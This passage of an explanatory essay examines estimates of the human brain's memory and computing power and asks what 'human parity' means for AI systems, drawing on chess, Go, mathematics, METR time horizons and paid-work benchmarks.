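He used his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they took tests that could detect even a vague memory, such as choosing the right answer from several. Many of the studies also tested people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses. A person who always picks the familiar picture from a pair has shown one bit of memory per pair, while a person who is right 75 per cent of the time has shown only about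 0.19 bits.

Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits. Merkle converts that to a few hundred megabytes, which is right for two bits per second over 70 years of waking hours but about three times too high for exactly 10⁹ bits.

A laptop with a one-terabyte disk can therefore hold several thousand times as much as a person remembers by Landauer's estimate, but only about a sixtieth of what the synapse count would allow.

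From the smaller figure, Merkle suggested that people could build a machine with human skills using little more hardware than they had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. Alan Turing had also used a memory figure to predict when machines would imitate people. But Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, or the size of working memory, which people use to multiply 24 by 17 in their heads. Landauer stated this limit in the title of his follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

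Such tests also don't measure most of what a person needs to do well in them. A reader can memorise a sentence in a few bits because she already knows the language, but the experiment counts only what the sentence adds. Landauer's figure is good evidence of how fast people take in new facts, but not of how much storage a mind needs.

### The traffic in the nerves

Von Neumann estimated memory from nerve traffic. In *The Computer and the Brain*, he assumed that each of 10¹⁰ neurons carries about 14 signals a second and multiplied by 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 60 years, to reach 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. That is 35 exabytes, above the top of the range Slate found. Merkle, who gives the figure as 10²⁰, thinks it is almost certainly too large. The figure measures storage only if the brain keeps every signal it carries, as von Neumann assumed. A system can carry far more data than it stores, as a home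 router does.

Zheng and Meister measured behaviour instead and found a very low rate. An expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute strikes about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

They found similar rates in other activities. A Speed Cards champion memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so he took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second. A record-holder in memorising binary digits managed about 5 a second. The rates for reading and recognising objects reach 30 to 50, so the "10" in the paper's subtitle is correct only to within a factor of about five.

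Zheng and Meister compare this with the capacity of the senses. They calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit 1.6 billion. They describe the ratio of sensory input to behaviour, about a hundred million to one, as perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio is this large partly because neighbouring cones see almost the same thing, so adding up their capacities counts much of the same information repeatedly. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second, which still leaves a ratio of ten million. A neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and sends about two bits with each spike, so it transmits information at about the same rate as a person's behaviour.

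They also use the rate to estimate the most a brain can have learned. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe 10 bits a second as the pace of a Speed Cards champion, but the champion's rate of 18 bits a second would give about 7 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They estimate that the synapses can hold ten thousand times what a person ever needs to store, so the brain can store it very inefficiently.

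Most of the replies concern what the rate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to his university's notice, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, estimated about 465 bits a second for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second.

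The arithmetic is right, but it treats every posture as equally likely at every moment. A knee that is straight now will probably be nearly straight a tenth of a second later, so most of those bits are predictable. Counting them all overstates the information, just as counting all the keys on the typist's keyboard does if the regularity of English is ignored. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the 10 bits include an action only if it changes the outcome of the task. Hitting a key harder doesn't count because the text stays the same. Walking over rough ground has outcomes too, but nobody seems to have measured its rate in this way.

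Zheng and Meister's argument about unconscious learning is weaker. They describe kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and whose visual cortex rewired itself as a result. Restricting the angles a kitten sees from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The example shows that one statistic of the visual world takes few bits to learn, but not that the same is true of everything a brain absorbs without noticing, and the 4-gigabyte limit depends on that broader claim.

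Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it concerns only conscious thought. We can't infer from it how much computing the brain does, just as we can't infer from the speed of a chess player's moves how much thinking lies behind them.

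### Addresses, copies and recall

The brain's memory and a computer's work differently, so they would not be comparable even if researchers agreed on the brain's capacity in bytes. A computer finds its data by numbered address, stores them separately from the processor and can copy them any number of times without error.

People have no such memory addresses, and hearing two bars of a song can bring back the rest. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*, adds that a computer's addresses are interchangeable, whereas location matters in a brain, where memory and processing are intertwined.

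People also rebuild memories from fragments and general knowledge, and can change them in the process. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. A week later, these students were more than twice as likely to remember broken glass as those who had heard the word "hit", although the film showed none. A working hard disk returns only what was stored on it, but a person's vivid recollection may contain detail that the brain never stored, which makes the number of bits in human memory hard to define.

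It is also uncertain where the brain stores memories. Cook doubts that synapses hold lifelong memories. Most spines in the hippocampus last only a couple of weeks, and fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. He proposes instead that memories depend on which genes are active in the cell's nucleus, though he admits this is speculation. Most neuroscientists still place memory in the synapses. But if Cook is right, multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse is the wrong way to estimate the brain's memory.

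### Bits in an analog brain

Slate argues that the brain can't be measured in bits because it is largely analog. A slight shift of an atom in a transistor has no lasting effect because the circuit rounds the result to a 0 or a 1, but a similar shift in a neuron might change the strength of a synapse. A quantity that varies continuously has infinitely many possible values, so describing it perfectly would take infinitely many bits.

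Smoothly varying quantities can still be measured in bits, as Claude Shannon showed when he founded information theory in 1948. Every physical quantity has some noise, and values closer together than the noise cannot be told apart. Suppose a voltage can lie anywhere between 0 and 100 millivolts, but random fluctuations blur it by about one millivolt. It then has about 100 usable values, or 6.6 bits. Making it ten times more precise adds only 3.3 bits. The measurements described above use this principle. A cone's voltage and the size of a spine head both vary smoothly, and researchers convert them to bits by measuring how much they vary when the cause stays the same.

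The most information a spike could carry depends on the timing precision one assumes. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) gives a formula for this limit. If a neuron fires r times a second and its spikes can be timed to within Δτ seconds, the limit is about log₂(e/(rΔτ)) bits per spike, where e is 2.718. At two spikes a second, this is about 9.4 bits with a precision of two milliseconds and about 6 bits with a precision of 20 milliseconds. Measured values are closer to 2 bits, because the stimulus only partly determines a spike's exact timing.

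So the brain's analog nature does not, in principle, prevent its memory from being counted in bits, but it is hard to decide which variations are noise. Alexander Dimitrov, who studies information theory in neuroscience, told Slate that "noise" means "the stuff we don't understand yet". If some of the variation that looks random turns out to matter, estimates of the brain's memory will rise.

The number of bits in a message depends on which other messages might have been sent, and *Information Theory and Cognition* gives this as one reason information theory has been awkward to apply to the mind. A memorised deck of cards holds 226 bits because we know how many orders are possible. Nobody can list all the weddings a guest might have attended, so there is no agreed number of bits for the memory of one. Shannon himself warned against applying his theory too loosely.

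## When a computer counts as equivalent to a brain

People who have a figure for the brain's speed or memory usually go on to name a computer that is "equivalent" to a brain. The word is clear when applied to two similar computers, because engineers can run the same program on both and time it. A brain does nothing that is clearly a FLOP and does not run programs engineers give it, so anyone who calls a computer equivalent to a brain has to say in what respect.

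### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an analogy. A builder wants to know whether she has enough bricks to bridge a river, and the only bridge she can study is an old one nearby. If it is made of bricks, she can count them, but if it is made of steel, she has to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. If she correctly arrives at 100,000, she knows that many bricks are enough for such a bridge. She doesn't know how few a cleverer builder would need, because she has studied one example and not the limits of bridge-building.

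She has not found the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge either, because the number would probably change depending on whether she matched the bridge's weight, its shape, its price or the traffic it carries.

Carlsmith began his research assuming that people who describe brains in FLOP/s share a clear idea of what they mean. He came to think that they have several ideas that are easy to confuse, and he sorts these into four groups. He suggests testing any definition of the brain's FLOP/s by applying it to a V100 GPU, which should give the GPU's known speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

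### Four meanings of "equivalent"

The simplest definition is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could do everything a brain does, by any method. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, seems to use this definition when he rates animals by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". But nobody knows how efficient the best possible program would be, and the minimum may be far lower than what the brain uses. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain does at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way that uses most of its resources. If so, the minimum would be close to what the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate this. The definition also fails Carlsmith's check, since it would rate a V100 running a wasteful program below the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that the chip performs.

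Other people want a machine that does the tasks in roughly the way the brain does, but they have to decide how close the match must be. A program could divide its work into two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, and use methods completely unlike the brain's within each half. Few people would call that a simulation of a brain, but hardly anyone thinks a simulation has to track every molecule either. David Marr distinguished the task a system performs from the algorithm it uses and from the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, so one could ask for the FLOP/s needed to run the brain's algorithm. But even a computer has no single algorithm in this sense. For example, the MOS 6502, the microprocessor on which Jonas and Kording tried out the methods of neuroscience, can run the game Donkey Kong. Someone who wants to play the game the way the 6502 does could copy its transistors,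 its logic gates, the circuits that add numbers, or only its overall plan.

The level of description greatly affects the estimate. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it performs. Simulating a 6502, an older processor, transistor by transistor took about a million cycles of a modern processor for each 6502 cycle. Some estimators count the spikes that reach the brain's synapses each second and assign a number of FLOPs to each one. Their figures may likewise be too high if synapses are to the brain what transistors are to a chip, or too low if much of the computation happens inside the synapse.

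Carlsmith based his own probabilities on a model with one unit for each neuron and one connection for each synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. He gave a 15 per cent chance that such a model needs less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30 per cent that it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and 30 per cent that it needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, leaving about a quarter for anything higher. He admits that the choice of model is somewhat arbitrary.

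A third group of definitions covers systems that people could find. Because a perfect program is of little use to people who cannot write it, one definition is based on how many FLOP/s the first human-built system with human abilities will use. This number matters most for predicting when machines will match people, and Carlsmith prefers it to the others in this group. But estimating it in advance requires knowing which research will succeed. Some of it can now be measured, since AI systems already write software from English descriptions, one of the tasks he listed in 2020. Another definition is based on a hypothetical engineer as good as evolution, which is hard to define and even harder to ask neuroscientists about.

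The remaining definitions are based on how engineers rate computers. "Operations per second" has no fixed meaning for a brain because the count depends on which events are treated as operations, and ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses. A more promising definition is the number of FLOP/s another computer would need to do every task that a perfect programmer could get the machine to do. This passes the V100 check, because no programmer can get more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of a V100.

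What a programmer could do with a brain, however, depends on what counts as programming. If it means talking and teaching, the brain's own ways of learning limit what the programmer can achieve. If it includes adjusting synapses directly, the programmer may end up building a different organ. Brette, who objects to calling the brain a computer, denies that it has settings a user could change at will.

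### Moravec's retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power without deciding how much computing a synapse does. His functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job seemed clear and robot vision programs did something similar.

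The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image and signals a difference in light across space, which indicates an edge, or over time, which indicates motion. That makes a million detections per image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one detection, so the retina's work comes to

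10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He meant the figure for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

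The factor of 100,000 is less certain than the calculation for the retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations a second. In the 1980s he made the retina calculation, scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

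Even the ratio based on neuron counts depends on which cells are included. Moravec's 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, which would give an estimate of only 10¹². Leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells brings the factor closer to 10,000. The ratio based on volume is also uncertain. With an area of one square centimetre, the upper limit Moravec gives, and a thickness of half a millimetre, the retina would have about a 30,000th of the brain's volume. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure, which would give about 4 × 10¹² by the same method.

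### Whether the retina stands for the cortex

The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Carlsmith therefore redid the estimate with two artificial networks that other researchers had trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, one in salamanders and one in primates. He estimated that they use roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with the 1,000 instructions a second that Moravec allowed. Scaled to the retina's million output cells, that is 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, though he is unsure how the networks would scale.

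He then scaled the old and new figures up to the brain in several ways, counting one of Moravec's instructions as roughly one FLOP.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's figure (FLOP/s) | Whole brain, from the newer networks (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
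| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The results run from 10¹² to 10²⁰. Most of the gap between the last two columns probably comes from different meanings of "equivalent". Moravec wanted a program that finds edges and motion, while the newer networks have to reproduce the cells' individual spikes. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence, partly because researchers had not yet looked for the smallest network that would work.

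Scaling up also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram or per cell as the retina. The retina is highly specialised, has fewer connections between its cells than the cortex, and probably changes less with experience. Signals run mostly one way through it, whereas cortical circuits have feedback loops. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the two tissues have different structures, and preferred to scale by neuron count. Moravec answered that vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, in which case his method overestimates the brain's computation. Several retina researchers told Carlsmith that they found the extrapolation reasonable.

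The method faces a more basic difficulty in the cortex, because nobody knows exactly what a given patch does. The primary visual cortex is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, but in mice the animal's movements also affect its activity. In recordings from 307 neurons in this area in monkeys, the image shown accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of the cells.

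Carlsmith tried the method on the visual cortex anyway, using an image classifier that needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If a classifier using ten times as much computation did a tenth of the visual cortex's work, the whole brain would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If one using a thousand times as much did only a hundredth of the primary visual cortex's work, the brain would need up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The factor of a thousand is meant to account for people's better eyesight, but he says it is "basically just pulled out of thin air".

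### Fast against slow, exact against noisy

Two machines with the same number of operations per second may not be able to do the same things. Suppose one worker does a thousand steps of arithmetic a second, and each member of a team of a thousand does one. The worker and the team can both double a thousand separate numbers in a second. But if the job is a chain of a thousand steps, each needing the result of the one before, the worker still takes a second, while the team usually takes about 17 minutes because only one member at a time has anything to do.

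The brain relies on many slow neurons working in parallel. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues with an invented version of Moravec, gives 200 spikes a second as the top rate of a typical neuron. In the half-second it takes to recognise a face, such a neuron can fire at most 100 times in a row. Under what neuroscientists call the "100-step rule", anything the brain does on this timescale must take no more than about 100 successive steps. A V100's clock ticks 500 million times in the same half-second. The V100 also works in parallel, since it has to perform about 100,000 FLOPs per tick to reach its rated speed, but it can run far more steps in sequence than a brain can.

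Doing steps in sequence can reduce the total amount of work. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer can look in the middle, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 looks. A device with time for only one step has to check all million entries at once. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain does. That is likely for tasks with shortcuts of this kind, but nobody knows how much of the brain's work has them. Some tasks don't. Doubling a thousand separate numbers, for example, takes a thousand operations whether they are done in sequence or all at once.

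It is also much easier to imitate an unreliable signal than to get an exact result from unreliable parts. A computer can imitate an unreliable signal by adding a random number to an exact one. Averaging independent signals reduces error only with the square root of their number, so reducing a 10 per cent error to 0.1 per cent takes 10,000 of them. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that this is why the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same quantity. If so, a digital machine could replace whole groups of neurons with a single number.

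Some operations take few resources in a brain but many in a digital computer. Sarpeshkar notes that an analog circuit can add two numbers by joining two currents in one wire, whereas a digital circuit needs many transistors. If the brain relies heavily on physical shortcuts like this, imitating it step by step would take far more FLOP/s than the task requires.

### Memory and traffic

A V100 can read about 10¹² bytes a second from memory and perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it reaches full speed only if a program does about 100 FLOPs with each byte it fetches. Programs that multiply large blocks of numbers can do this, but others cannot. In a brain, the synapse that stores a weight also applies it, so there is little to fetch.

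How a V100 compares with a brain therefore depends on what one measures. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 moves 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. It matches the brain in arithmetic if Moravec's 10¹⁴ is right. But it has only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of on-board memory. At one byte per synapse, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold the brain's weights. Together those chips would perform between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Each chip uses 300 watts, while the whole brain uses about 20.

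Moravec wrote that throughout the history of computing, machines had had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the brain has 10¹⁴ bytes, which matches his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He took this as agreement between the two estimates, but it depends on his choice of scaling. His earlier figure of 10¹³ instructions per second would have given ten bytes for each instruction per second. The pattern has not held for GPUs, and the V100, for example, has about 1/3,000 of the memory his rule implies.

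AI Impacts tried to estimate the brain's computing power from the signals passing between its neurons. It counted each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and found that eight supercomputers could perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second they achieved in a standard test. At the same ratio, the brain would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers choose this ratio to suit the programs they expect to run, and they have changed it over time, so the brain need not have the same ratio.

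### Better software or more hardware

In the early 1970s, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was working on robot vision with a computer that performed about a million instructions a second, which was too slow for even a simple version of the task. He concluded that the field needed vastly more computing power.

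The two views are less opposed than they sound, because better software can make up for slower hardware, and vice versa. AI Impacts has drawn curves connecting combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well. The brain is one point on such a curve, and a faster machine with cruder software may be another. For example, Google researchers made an image classifier 22 times smaller than a well-known one by accepting a 5 to 7 per cent drop in accuracy. Memory can replace computation too. A machine that stored every answer in an impossibly large table would need hardly any FLOP/s, so Carlsmith has to assume that other resources are sufficient but not absurdly abundant.

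Yudkowsky's criticism of Moravec is that the computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much its builders know about minds, and that we know almost nothing about how the two are related. So even with a correct figure for the brain, we could not work out how much computing power a particular group of builders needs. When Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not answered the obvious objections, Moravec replied that computing power determined how fast AI progressed under current circumstances. His claim is about the builders of the 1990s, and it could be true even if a genius would have needed less computing power.

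Training can also turn computing power into software. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, and then to copy the results into every robot. A million robots can then use the results of one round of training, without each having to learn separately as people do.

### What "enough" is good for

Carlsmith avoids many of these problems by asking only how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, which need not be the smallest amount or the only one. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

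This can be useful even though the estimate is rough. Ten V100s perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $100,000 in 2020. If he is right, a small company could already afford the arithmetic needed to run a human-level system, but lacked the software, the memory or the means of training one. If his estimate is 100 times too low, the Fugaku supercomputer could still perform enough arithmetic. If it is too high, a small company could have afforded the arithmetic even more easily.

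The claim is hard to refute, because when a program falls short on a fast enough computer, one can always blame the program. Evidence for it has to come from parts of the brain, such as the retina. Meister told Carlsmith that the obstacle to artificial retinas is connecting the device to the fibres of the optic nerve in the right way, not computation.

An estimate of this kind does not support the opposite argument, that a machine with fewer than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cannot match a person. To establish that, someone would have to show that no program could match a person with less computation, just as the builder would have to show that nobody could cross the river with fewer bricks.

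## What human parity means

Any estimate of the computing power needed to match a person depends on what counts as a match. A claim of human parity therefore has to state the tasks, the measure, the people the machine is compared with, and the tools it may use.

Suppose a company announces that its program translates as well as people do. The claim may be true of restaurant menus but false of contracts. "People" could mean language students or professional translators. The program might make more mistakes than a professional but cost a hundredth as much and finish in a second, so a tourist and a lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether it has reached parity. The result also depends on whether the program and the people can each look words up.

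### Calculators, chess and Go

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster, more cheaply and more reliably than anyone, so it passed parity with the best human experts on this task long ago. It cannot decide which numbers to multiply, and that is the harder part of an accountant's job. An accountant with a calculator gets the same answers as the calculator, so the machine is ahead only if people have to work without tools.

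In chess, the date of parity depends heavily on which players computers are compared with. Mac Hack VI, a program written at MIT, beat a human player in a tournament game in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Computers reached parity with club players earlier in those thirty years and with grandmasters later. People can also use computers when they play. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers, and Kasparov attributed their win to how well they directed the machines.

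Go also raises the question of reliability. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. A member of DeepMind's staff placed its stones on the board, and few people minded, because the task was to choose the moves. But in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was stronger than any professional. Researchers had used another program to search for its weaknesses, and Pelrine exploited one by slowly encircling a group of its stones, a threat it failed to recognise. The program usually played far above human level, but it made mistakes that a good amateur would avoid.

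### Uneven abilities

Among people, many abilities tend to go together. A student who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly organise a birthday party. The same inference fails for AI systems. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions about what AI would do that year, and it reviewed them in August. By then, several systems had scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad. The review reported no known case of a system planning a wedding for 100 guests, including caterers, budget and seating, and left open whether any system could yet manage a child's party.

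Abilities can be just as uneven within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, affect the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involving the software for running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on such agents, which would be almost $6 million over a working year. So an agent that matches a researcher in quality may still cost more.

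The most extreme case is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

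The AI's proof surpasses what any person had managed if the measure is whether the theorem is proved, but it falls well short of an ordinary journal article if the measure is explanation. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

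The proof was also joint work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Together they did what no mathematician had done alone. Like the amateurs' win in the 2005 chess tournament, this is a different achievement from parity between the model and the mathematician.

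AI performs far worse in robotics than in mathematics, and its results there depend heavily on the tools it uses. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that general-purpose AI models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can navigate and handle objects when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

People do not consciously direct each joint, because the spinal cord and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, handle much of that control. Using a controller to do the same for a robot is therefore not necessarily cheating. The human baseline could be a person using their own body or steering the same robot, and people would probably do worse when steering the robot.

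### Human working time as a yardstick

Some measures compare machines with people without referring to hardware. The simplest is a human baseline, the results people get on the same test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time people need to complete a task as its baseline. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the details.

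METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, which can be written as

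chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often take it for the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour problems still counts as one-hour work, not as one long task. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its time horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded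 at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart of this trend to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against reading it that way.

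The human times are one weak point. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. A task that nobody has completed has no human time, which was the case for proving the Riemann hypothesis until November.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much these problems matter. If the human times are wrong by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than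 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the systems. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart.

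The choice of people and tasks limits the result further. METR's professionals started each task with no background on the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole.

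METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

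The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with work inside AI companies. He used a model's general benchmark scores to estimate the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were 33 times as long as the lengths OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Critics suggested that some of those tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If 15 per cent were, an agent would have to solve 94 per cent of the others to succeed at 80 per cent overall. On the curve above, with k equal to 1, this would lower its 80 per cent horizon from a quarter of h to a sixteenth. That would explain a fourfold gap, but for a 33-fold gap, impossible tasks would have to be more common or the curve flatter.

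### Paid work

Another approach is to give AI agents jobs that people have already done for money. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 such projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder puts their value at $144,000 and the number of freelancers at 358. An average project therefore took a freelancer about 25 hours and cost $600.

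An agent has to complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or 6 of 240 projects. Less than eight months later Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, roughly twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

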